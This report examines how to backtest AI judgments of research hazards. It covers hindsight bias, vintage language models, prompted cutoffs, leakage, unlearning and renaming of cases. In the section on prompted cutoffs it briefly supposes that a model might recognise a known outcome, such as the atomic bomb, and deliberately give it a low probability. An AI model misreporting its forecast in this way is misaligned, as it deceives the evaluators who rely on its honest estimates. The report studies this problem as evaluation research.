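# Testing AI judgments of research hazards against past discoveries

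## What would it mean to backtest a forecaster of research hazards?

Occasionally a line of research leads to large-scale harm. The discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938 led to the atomic bomb in under seven years. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers sold for decades as safe refrigerants and spray-can propellants, were later found to destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Other research has frightened people without doing the harm they feared. In the 1970s, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), but the epidemics some of them feared did not occur. Funders, review boards and governments would like to tell these two kinds of research apart in advance, and AI systems can now offer an opinion. In this report, a hazard forecaster is any person or AI system that estimates the chance that a line of research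 will lead to large-scale harm.

It is hard to know whether to believe a forecaster of research hazards, because its forecasts can take decades to check. Suppose a model gives a new technique a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within twenty years. After twenty years we will know whether the catastrophe happened, but the decision about the technique will be long past and the model long out of use. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking a forecaster open questions, waiting for them to resolve and then scoring the answers. It also calls this method impractical for judging models quickly, because it can take months or years.

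The usual way to avoid waiting for outcomes is a backtest, in which a forecaster answers questions as of a past date and the outcomes are already on record. Traders test investment strategies this way on old prices. Retrodiction, a related term, means deriving an already known outcome from information that predates it. The model should have seen no text from after the cutoff date. Leakage is any route by which information from after that date influences the model's answer or the choice of question.

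Leakage is narrower than knowing the outcome. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models keep to a cutoff, distinguishes memorization, where the model has absorbed a later fact, from leakage, where its answer depends on that fact. It also distinguishes both from good reasoning under a cutoff, which can still lead to a wrong prediction. For example, a model limited to what was in print in 1938 might reason well and still give fission weapons a low probability.

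A hazard was foreseeable at a given date if the public literature of that date supported a probability for it well above that of comparable research lines, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Almost any branch of chemistry could conceivably produce a disaster, so everything would be foreseeable if it were enough that somebody could have imagined the harm. If the harm had to be more likely than not, hardly any hazard worth worrying about would qualify. Under this definition, a hazard with a 5 percent chance was foreseeable if similar research had a one in a thousand chance, even though the harm would probably not have happened.

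### Why not ask the experts?

A backtest needs someone to judge what the literature of 1938 supported. The natural candidates are physicists and historians, who all know what happened next. Their judgments may therefore show hindsight bias, the human tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known. The classic evidence for this bias comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whose *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) reports three experiments with university students in Israel.

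In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and assigned probabilities to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage, while each of four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence was false for three of the four. Students who read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, compared with 57.2 percent among those who had read that the British won. A Gurka victory, which did not happen, averaged 21.3 percent without the added sentence and 38.4 percent among students who had read that it did happen.

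Fischhoff ran this six times with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The report roughly doubled the odds they gave it. The odds grew by a larger factor when the outcome had seemed less likely beforehand. For example, the probability given to the true outcome of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 rose from 11.2 to 30.6 percent, which is about three and a half times the odds. This is a problem for judging catastrophes, because most of them looked unlikely beforehand.

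The outcome that students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 for importance on a seven-point scale, against 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkas had won. Someone who reads the physics journals of the 1930s today faces the same problem on a larger scale, because the papers that led to the bomb now stand out from the rest.

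Students who knew an outcome had trouble setting it aside even when they tried. The second experiment told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave it 9.2 points more than students who really did not know it, which was not significantly different from the original 10.8. In the third, 94 students had to guess what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and they overshot by 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. So a scientist's memory of having been worried in 1974 is weak evidence unless the worry was written down at the time.

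FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three replication attempts with mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas records two later attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the failures are probably better evidence about the size of the effect with these short passages than about whether it exists. But the experiment that Chen and colleagues replicated is the one that matters most for backtesting, because its participants try to ignore what they know.

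Fischhoff conceded that some of the rise could be legitimate learning, since a judge who hears that the Gurkas won has learned something about mountain warfare. That does not help a backtest, because the forecaster of the day had not learned it yet. A more serious limitation is that his subjects were students reading about strangers. Experts looking back on their own field might do better, but they also have far more to forget than one sentence. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that researchers cannot put new questions to archives, and although they can question living witnesses, later experience has shaped what those witnesses say.

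A language model that had read nothing after the cutoff date would not have this trouble. Developers have built a few of these, known as vintage models, by training them from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. A cheaper alternative is a prompted cutoff, which instructs a present-day model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date. Fischhoff's second experiment gave people the same kind of instruction, and Liu and colleagues found that models often fail to follow it too.

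### Four claims in one judgment

"This research could end in catastrophe" bundles together four claims:

1. The phenomenon is possible.
2. It can cause harm, either because someone can turn it into a weapon or because the harm follows from ordinary use.
3. The harm is large, by a threshold fixed in advance (so many deaths, say).
4. It comes within a stated time.

A forecaster can be right about one claim and wrong about the next. A physicist might see that a chain reaction in uranium was possible and still think any bomb would be too heavy to carry. A toxicologist might correctly find a gas harmless to breathe and never ask what it does in the stratosphere. In the recombinant DNA debate, the technique plainly worked, and people argued about the second and third claims.

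If each probability assumes that the claims above it hold, the chance of the whole chain is their product. A forecaster who gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.3 arrives at 0.03, and so does one who gives 0.1, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.5. The first thinks the phenomenon is probably real but mostly harmless, while the second thinks it is probably not real but would be dangerous if it were. A test that records only the final 3 percent can't distinguish them. Their advice would also differ, because the second should become very alarmed if somebody demonstrates the effect, and the first should not.

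A drawback of scoring the claims separately is that the later ones, which matter most for policy, will have the fewest resolved cases. A conditional claim resolves only if the ones before it came true, so if the phenomenon turns out not to exist, the other three claims can't be scored.

Tests of scientific forecasting already split their questions in a similar way. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) introduces CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions built from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. CUSP scores feasibility, mechanism, solution strategy and timing separately, but none of these categories covers whether an advance does harm, or how much.

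### The test, step by step

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) sets out a six-step protocol for backtesting systems that propose research questions and pilots it in astronomy. A version for hazards could reuse most of this procedure and would go roughly as follows.

A backtest needs a date before the answer became public and far enough back for the outcome to be clear. Mao recommends at least four years for astronomy questions, but a hazard may need several decades. Using several dates for each case would be sensible, because the year in which the forecaster's probability starts to climb is more informative than a probability from a single date.

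Confine the model, by one of the two methods above. Any documents the model can search need the same cutoff.

The backtest needs one question for each of the four claims, with the time limit and the threshold for "large" stated. Writing these questions is harder than it looks, because the wording can reveal the answer. Asking a model whose knowledge ends in 1938 about uranium in particular gives away much of the answer, since a forecaster then would have had ninety-odd elements and many other sciences to consider.

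A backtest also needs control cases to measure how often the forecaster raises false alarms. These are past research lines that did no harm, whether or not anyone feared them. In drug safety, *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar set of cases for testing whether data-mining software could spot side effects before regulators announced them. The 62 positive cases came from warnings that the US Food and Drug Administration added to drug labels in 2013. The 75 negative controls were random pairings of the same drugs and side effects, checked to make sure the labels did not list them. Because both sets contained the same drugs and side effects, software could not do well merely by learning which drugs had a bad reputation. The work was laborious even in a field with good records, with ten filtering rules cutting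 975 label changes to 91 before the final selection. It would be harder for research hazards, because nobody keeps a list of research lines that did no harm.

The testers store the model version, the prompts and the responses before they compare anything with the outcome, and they edit nothing afterwards. Because they already know the outcome in a backtest, they could easily reword a prompt, in good faith, until the model produced something impressive. Mao regards freezing the answers as the rule on which the whole protocol depends.

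To score the forecasts, someone first has to decide what happened, and people can disagree about that more than one would expect. When two human annotators independently labelled the fate of research questions in Mao's study, their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Whether a bomb went off is easier to judge than whether later papers "partially addressed" a question. But when nobody has tried to turn a phenomenon to harm, judging whether it *can* be done is about as hard as judging those papers.

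Once outcomes are known, the standard measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 20 percent scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the harm occurred and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it did not. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe.

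The Brier score also shows why the controls matter. A forecaster who answers 90 percent to everything averages 0.01 on three real hazards, which is close to perfect. The same answer scores 0.81 on a control, so adding nine controls raises the average over all twelve cases to 0.61. A forecaster who says 25 percent every time, and so shows no insight into any case, gets 0.19. One who says 50 percent for the real hazards and 5 percent for the controls gets 0.06 without ever calling a catastrophe more likely than not.

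### Who has proposed such tests, and who has run one

Backtesting predictions about research is older than language models. Researchers in literature-based discovery write software that looks for unnoticed connections between published findings. According to *Literature-based discovery*, a critique of how the field evaluates itself, the most common test is to give the system only the papers from before a known discovery and see how highly it ranks that discovery. The critique objects that the field keeps reusing the same few famous discoveries. One remedy is timeslicing, which checks the system's predictions against everything published after a cutoff date. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* used medical abstracts up to the end of 2005 to predict relations that first appeared between 2006 and 2015, and had 1,193,495 such relations to check against.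 Catastrophes from research are too rare for timeslicing, so a hazard backtest has to use something like the older method and rely on a few well-known cases.

The Einstein test for language models is whether a model confined to physics from before general relativity could arrive at the theory. Mao froze 200 research questions in August 2026 to be scored against the literature of 2027 to 2030, which removes the problem of later knowledge but means waiting for that literature to appear. This work concerns discoveries, and as of October 2026 the preprint literature appears to contain no study that confines a model to writings from before an earlier date and asks it about the hazards of research.

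The nearest thing to such a backtest is a small experiment on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life. In December 2024 a group of scientists published a 299-page report on their dangers. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used the weeks before publication to test whether models could work out the report's conclusions while these were still private. Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict the consequences of releasing such a bacterium. Their answers were graded out of 100 against the report. The ten who had help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 28.5, and the two who had only web search averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Esvelt, who had co-written the report, then questioned the models himself, trying not to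 reveal what it said. Sonnet's summary scored 80, and the summary from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5.

This guards against leakage better than any prompted cutoff, because the report was not yet public and no model could have read it. The hazard was also far from obvious, since all 43 people who wrote the report and its companion article had started out sceptical. But the answer key is expert opinion rather than observed harm, the models gave no scorable probabilities, and both models are now about two years old. The gap between 28.5 and 80 is the most useful result for anyone planning a backtest. The same model did badly with people who did not know the answer and well with someone who did, and Esvelt grants that he cannot rule out having leaked something through his prompts. The test also had no control case, such as a second organism that experts had feared and then cleared,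 so it is hard to say how much of the 80 was foresight and how much was the model following a worried expert's lead.

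## How can a model be confined to what was known at a given date?

Anyone running a backtest can train a vintage model only on text from before the date, prompt an existing model to ignore anything later, or try to remove or disguise the later knowledge. Training from scratch comes closest to real ignorance, but it is expensive and produces weak models. Prompting costs almost nothing and can be used with the strongest models, but they follow the instruction only partly. Removal is still mostly a proposal, and the evidence on disguise comes from a small experiment whose result is less clear than it first appears.

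### Training only on old text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text, its corpus. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. If the corpus stops in 1930, the model's knowledge should stop there too, although in practice some later text gets into the corpus.

Talkie is the largest vintage model that its makers knew of in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has an earlier cutoff and 7.24 billion parameters. It was trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens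 of text from 1700 to 1913.

Luo and colleagues also describe GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained only on text from 1900 or earlier, and Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Ranke-4B's cutoff dates make it the most interesting model for the fission case, but Luo and colleagues left it out of their tests, so its capability is hard to judge. Anyone planning to use it would first have to find out which versions are available.

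All of this text started on paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same old texts, one transcribed by people and one by conventional scanning software. For a given amount of computation, the scanned version gave only 30 percent of the learning efficiency of the human transcription. Simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70 percent. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old page, which can expose the model to knowledge from after the cutoff date. The talkie team is therefore building its own transcription system.

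To limit scanning errors, Luo and colleagues kept only books with high scanning scores, dropped short fragments and rejoined words that the software had split at line breaks. Conventional software makes the most errors on complicated layouts, so pages full of equations and tables probably contain more errors than novels do, which is a problem for a test about physics or chemistry.

A model's vocabulary can also carry later knowledge. A program called a tokenizer divides the training text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build that list from modern text, so a word coined after the cutoff might have its own entry. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building a list of 32,000 tokens from their historical corpus.

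#### Teaching an old model to answer questions

A freshly trained model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers use instruction tuning, a further round of training on example requests and good responses. The usual examples come from living people or from modern models, so they reintroduce information from after the cutoff date.

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples they made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's responses and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones, which raised its average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that feedback from a modern model shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Listicles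 are harmless, but a modern judge might also reward a modern attitude to technological risk, and talkie could then sound worried about a new technique without having learned any later facts.

TypewriterLM's tuning was much stricter. Luo and colleagues accepted a response only if every word came from a pre-1913 source passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Numbers had to come from the passage too, and a program discarded any response that broke the rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 responses, and people checked them for later knowledge. Luo and colleagues then trained the 1913 model on these examples to write questions, which gave a second set of 287,860 pairs.

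The strictness seems to reduce performance only a little. In comparisons on 376 prompts that made sense for a historical model, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5 percent of the time against GPT-1900, whose tuning used unrestricted responses from modern models. However, TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters, so one might have expected it to win. A hazard backtest needs probabilities, but neither the talkie team nor the TypewriterLM team reports teaching its model to state them. Testers could instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

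#### How weak are these models?

To see how much training on an old corpus hurts performance, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. Talkie did worse on average, but about half the gap on knowledge tests disappeared once they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

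Comparisons with other models are less favorable. One test Luo and colleagues used is ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent. GPT-1900 scored 23.9 percent, TypewriterLM 27.9 and talkie 35.6. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with only 1.55 billion parameters, scored 28.2, and the newer Qwen3-4B scored 51.6. A model that does poorly on these questions is unlikely to be much help with nuclear physics.

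Some of this weakness comes from the language of the tests. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite 2,048 questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent on the rewritten questions, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2 to 40.0. Talkie scored 52.3, almost level with Qwen3-4B. A hazard backtest should therefore put its questions in the English of the period, or it will understate the vintage model's ability.

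The models also lack much of the knowledge people had at the time, so unfamiliar English is not the whole explanation. When Luo and colleagues asked about major events from before each model's cutoff, talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5 percent of them, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 percent. These gaps make a failed backtest hard to interpret. If a vintage model gives fission weapons a low probability, the literature may not have supported a higher one, or the model may not have learned what the literature contained.

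One remedy would be to supply the relevant papers along with the question, but TypewriterLM can take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, which is perhaps one or two short papers. Somebody would also have to choose them, and a person who knows what was later discovered would tend to choose the papers that turned out to matter.

Vintage models can make limited use of ideas that were absent from their training text. Levine and colleagues gave a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades later, to models trained on pre-1931 text, and some of the models wrote short programs that worked. One model, talkie, was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small edits to the examples, but performance improved slowly with scale.

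Scale may help with the rest too. Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they were training a GPT-3-level model and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for something like the original ChatGPT. Ordinary models reached those levels in 2020 and 2022, so even a successful version would be years behind the systems whose judgment of hazards people now want to check. Results from a backtest of talkie would apply to a much stronger model only by analogy.

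#### A model for every year

Finance researchers have a similar problem, because a model trained on text about the 2008 crash can't be fairly tested on predicting it. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) responded by building a separate version of ChronoGPT for every year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the 1999 version on only 7 billion tokens of pre-2000 text, making about three passes through it. They trained each later version by continuing from the previous one with newer text, which takes less compute than starting again.

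In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of training data. The researchers dated web pages by when a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 might have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain anything from 2016, so dating errors don't let later information into the training data. Each model took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. The computation needed for training grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so a single pass over talkie's corpus would need about 26 times as much.

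For instruction tuning, Yan and colleagues used the same kind of word restriction as TypewriterLM, with about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs per year. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, instead used GPT-4.1 to screen existing examples for anything that became known or important after 1999. They kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 passed with full confidence, more than 425,000 in total.

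These models are also weak. The tuned versions of ChronoGPT won between 12.6 and 16.8 percent of comparisons with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model trained on about 31 times as much text. DatedGPT's 2024 version beat ChronoGPT's in 81 percent of comparisons. But Yan and colleagues report that DatedGPT scored 23 to 24 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. The version with a 2023 cutoff predates the report on mirror bacteria, but it is unlikely to produce anything useful about them.

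Models with cutoffs of 1913 or 1930 are weak mostly because so little clean text survives from before those dates. An early cutoff does not seem to weaken a model by itself. DatedGPT's 2013 and 2024 versions, which were trained on about the same amount of text, averaged 39.4 and 41.8 across seven tests.

### Telling a modern model to forget

Prompting a model to use only what was known at the cutoff date avoids all this work and preserves a strong model's full ability to reason, but the model still has the knowledge it gained from training on later text.

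The most direct test of whether a model obeys a cutoff date is to ask it for a later fact that it is known to have. Liu and colleagues collected about 300 events that nobody could have predicted, such as the 2012 grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. They first confirmed that a model could recall the date of the event. Then they set a cutoff a week, a month or a year before the event and asked for the date again, so the model should have declined to answer. When told not to use later information, GPT-4o still gave the right date in 38.0 percent of cases with a one-week gap, 9.5 percent with a month and 3.5 percent with a year. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 97.7, 94.4 and 71.7 percent. Asking Gemini to check its own answer and try again reduced these figures to 20.0, 7.1 and 3.8 percent.

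Backtests that use several dates to see when the forecaster's probability begins to climb can be misleading. If leakage is worst just before the event, a model with no foresight could produce the same climb.

A model can also obey the instruction without giving an honest forecast. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, models predicted share prices a year ahead. A prediction within 3 percent of the real price counted as leakage. An explicit ban on later information cut GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6 to 7.2 percent, but the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about 72 dollars to 491. The model apparently avoided the true price by giving implausible ones. In a hazard test, a model could similarly recognise the atomic bomb and deliberately give it a low probability.

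Scientific literature gave the worst results. Liu and colleagues asked models for notable computer science papers in a given field that had appeared before a cutoff, and no style of prompt brought leakage below 38 percent. GPT-4o's leakage stayed above 80 percent with every prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that a paper's date is a minor detail in the training data compared with its content. This failure matters more here than the failure with share prices, because a hazard forecaster has to know which papers existed at a date such as 1973.

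#### When the later fact is never mentioned

The tasks so far used questions directly about the fact the model was not supposed to know. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares such questions with ones that depend on a later event without naming it. The direct questions include 675 on facts such as who is president at the cutoff date, and 303 on words whose meaning has since changed, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The remaining 689 questions are indirect. With a cutoff in 2018, for example, the right year for the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, because a forecaster in 2018 could not have known that the pandemic would delay the Games to 2021.

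Averaged across DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, prompted cutoffs worked for about 82.5 percent of the factual items and 70.0 percent of the word meanings, but only 19.2 percent of the items with a hidden cause. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on the hidden-cause items. The cutoffs worked for 70 to 72 percent of them with DeepSeek-R1 and 48 to 53 percent with OpenAI's o3.

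The difference between the kinds of question is understandable, because the date in the instruction bears directly on who is president. To answer the Olympics question correctly, a model has to recognize that the Games were held in 2021 because of the pandemic, that the pandemic came after the cutoff, and that the usual four-year cycle would otherwise have held, though nothing in the question prompts it to check. Gao and colleagues suggest that missing dates in the training text contribute to the failures, since a model can't easily set aside later knowledge if it never learned when that knowledge arose.

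Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models briefly restate the cutoff date, recall relevant facts available by then, with their years, or do both before answering. Doing both raised success on the hidden-cause questions from 50.5 to 66.4 percent for GPT-4o, from 39.0 to 58.6 percent for Llama 3.3, and from 61.6 to 70.2 percent for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

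These figures can't be compared with the 19.2 percent from Gao and colleagues, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o already scored much higher on the filtered set before any change to the prompt.

Telling a model to think step by step usually improves performance, but here it lowered GPT-4o's score from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning aloud leads a model to retrieve later facts and rely on them. The instruction made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before it answers. That fits the good results for DeepSeek-R1, so the problem may be reasoning by models that weren't trained to do it, more than reasoning itself.

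Asai and colleagues also varied the time between cutoff and event, using 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth century onwards. They asked Llama 3.3 whether each event had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before it. The plain instruction worked 72.0 percent of the time on average, and using the two short statements together raised this to 89.5 percent. Even then, when the model was asked about events by name, its answers showed knowledge of roughly one in ten that had not yet happened by the cutoff.

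Hazard questions are a difficult kind of hidden-cause question. Suppose a tester asks a modern model to estimate, as of 1970, the chance that CFCs will do large-scale harm. The model could give a high number without mentioning ozone, because nearly all its training text about CFCs was written by people who knew about the damage. It would also focus on the property that best fits the outcome, as Fischhoff's students did once they believed they knew it. A leak in an answer about the Olympics shows up as the wrong year, but a leak in a hazard estimate might only raise it from 3 percent to 15 percent, which nobody could detect from the answer.

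Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But newer models also recall more, and Liu and colleagues found that models with better recall tended to leak more, so it isn't clear whether newer models would leak less overall.

### Deleting or disguising what the model knows

Developers can try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model instead of asking the model to ignore it. Machine unlearning does this by altering the model's parameters, usually for reasons of privacy, copyright or safety. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes using unlearning to test whether models can make discoveries.

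The proposal starts from a known result T, such as a theorem. The tester lists T's "forget-closure", which contains every statement and paraphrase of T, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any longer chain of reasoning from which a model could reconstruct it. The tester then uses an unlearning method to remove the whole closure from the model, and checks that the knowledge is gone, including whether a little further training brings it back. Finally, the tester gives the model basic axioms and tools, asks it to derive T again, and uses a proof checker or hidden tests to check whether it has succeeded.

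Yang's position paper reports no experiment. He suggests a theorem of moderate difficulty and a well-known text-search algorithm as pilots, because software can verify both. He also cites work showing that models can often rebuild deleted facts from related ones, and that some deletion methods stop a model from stating a fact but leave it in the parameters.

Testing a model by making it forget a discovery would be much harder for hazards than for theorems, because no proof checker can confirm that a line of research leads to catastrophe. The amount of related knowledge to remove would also be enormous. To make a model forget the atomic bomb, a developer would have to remove Hiroshima, the Cold War, nuclear power and a good part of the fiction and politics of the last eighty years. Training a model from scratch on old text might be simpler.

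The two tests should also delete different things. Yang wants the intermediate results removed because they would make the derivation too easy. A backtest has to keep every intermediate result that was in print by the cutoff date, because a forecaster of the time could have used it. So the closure would need a date limit, and somebody would have to sort the knowledge inside it by year.

#### Changing the names

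Testers can disguise an episode by describing it without its familiar names. The model may then have to judge it on its merits. Finance researchers do this by masking company names. Disguise takes little effort, and because it changes only the question, it works even on models whose parameters outsiders can't change.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on how automated discovery systems decide which findings to accept, tried this in a small experiment on episodes from physics. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick, from each pair of candidate explanations, the one that reinterpreted the existing description of the physics. Three of the five pairs were historical: relativity against Lorentz's aether, quasicrystals against an explanation from ordinary crystals, and dark energy against dust that dims distant supernovae. The other two were constructed as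 controls. The model made twelve attempts at each pair, and guessing would score 50 percent.

With the real names, the model was right 87 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each candidate fitted the data, it was right 48 percent of the time. Without the statistics, it was right 53 percent of the time. They think the model behaved on these episodes as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging.

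The results for individual episodes complicate this. Relativity stayed at 100 percent under every disguise, because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Quasicrystals fell from 100 to 50 percent and dark energy from 67 to 42. Together, the three historical episodes fell from 89 to 64 percent. The two constructed controls fell the most, from 83 to 25 percent. They have no history for a model to recall, so the names must have helped in some other way, probably by conveying what the quantities meant. Renaming therefore seems to have removed some of the information about the physics as well as the cues to memory.

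Disguising a hazard would run into both difficulties. Atomic number 92 identifies uranium whatever the tester calls it, and a description of CFCs detailed enough to support a forecast would probably identify them too. Removing those details would withhold information that was readily available to a forecaster in 1938 or 1970. He et al. likewise avoid masks because they can destroy information.

Renaming is still useful as a check on a prompted cutoff. If a model gives uranium 40 percent and the same facts under invented names 5 percent, something about the names is raising the estimate substantially, so the 40 percent is not very reliable.

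### Which dates do the existing models cover?

The fission case needs a model with a cutoff in the 1930s, ideally just before fission was discovered at the end of 1938. Talkie's cutoff is eight years earlier than that, before the discovery of the neutron in 1932. The recombinant DNA and CFC cases need a cutoff in the early 1970s, but none of the models described here has one between 1965 and 1998.

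Copyright explains much of this pattern. Levine and colleagues ended their corpus at the end of 1930 because earlier works are in the public domain in the United States. That limit moves forward one year every January, so under the same rule papers from 1938 will enter the public domain in 2034 and those from 1973 in 2069. A developer with licences from journal publishers would not have to wait, but might be unable to release the corpus for others to inspect.

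GPT-1964 shows how a shortage of free text can limit a model with a later cutoff. Its developer, mhla, trained it on books from 1900 to 1922 and newspapers from 1900 to 1964. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the same as GPT-1900, but its page, *GPT-1964*, opens with a warning that it is "mostly useless" because it was trained on too many newspapers and now just writes like one. StoriesLM, another family of models trained on newspapers, has cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. According to Luo and colleagues, its models have only 110 million parameters and a design based on BERT, which is better suited to filling in missing words than to writing answers.

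A model with the right cutoff date could still have been trained on too little scientific research. Papers from the Royal Society make up 70 million of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, or 0.13 percent. Science's total share is higher, because the library books that dominate the corpus include scientific works, but new findings tend to appear in journals first. The Royal Society collection runs to 1996, which suggests that suitable text for the 1970s exists even if nobody has trained a general model on it.

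The models' reliance on English sources is another limitation for the fission case. TypewriterLM has no sources in languages other than English, and talkie's corpus is almost entirely English because its makers wanted to check the documents themselves. Much of the important physics of the 1920s and 1930s appeared in German, including Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's report announcing the evidence for fission. An English-only model would get some of this work only through reviews and translations, often late.

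The table compares the available cutoffs with the dates the three cases need. A prompted cutoff can be set to any of these dates, but with the leakage described above.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Fission (needs the 1930s) | Recombinant DNA and CFCs (need the early 1970s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | Too early | Too early |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | Too early; English only | Too early |
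| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | Eight years short; almost all English | Too early |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | Range fits; ability and availability need checking | Too early |
| StoriesLM | Several, 1900 to 1963 | 110 million | Range fits; newspapers only, poorly suited to writing answers | About ten years short |
| GPT-1964 | 1964 | 3.29 billion | Too late | Several years short; writes newspaper prose |
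| ChronoGPT | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | Under 2 billion | Too late | Too late |
| DatedGPT | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | Too late | Too late |

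## How does later knowledge get in, and how much does it inflate the score?

Some later text usually gets into a model's training data despite its makers' intended cutoff date. Talkie's corpus should end in 1930, but the model correctly named the US president of 1936 and listed New Deal laws he had signed. Levine and colleagues say that it can also give some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. Before asking talkie about uranium, a tester would have to check whether it has picked up information about the bombing of Hiroshima.

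### Later text in an old corpus

Misdated files are the best-documented source of leaks. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to the way library records date a series. The main date in a book's record is the year of printing, but for a journal or an annual report it can be the year the series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter. One leaked fact, that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably came from a late volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Luo and colleagues have not yet traced a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

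The same mistake would be especially harmful in a test about science, because scientists publish mostly in journals. If a corpus with a 1938 cutoff dated every volume of *Nature* to 1869, the year of the first volume, it would include the 1939 issues on fission and everything the journal later printed about the bomb.

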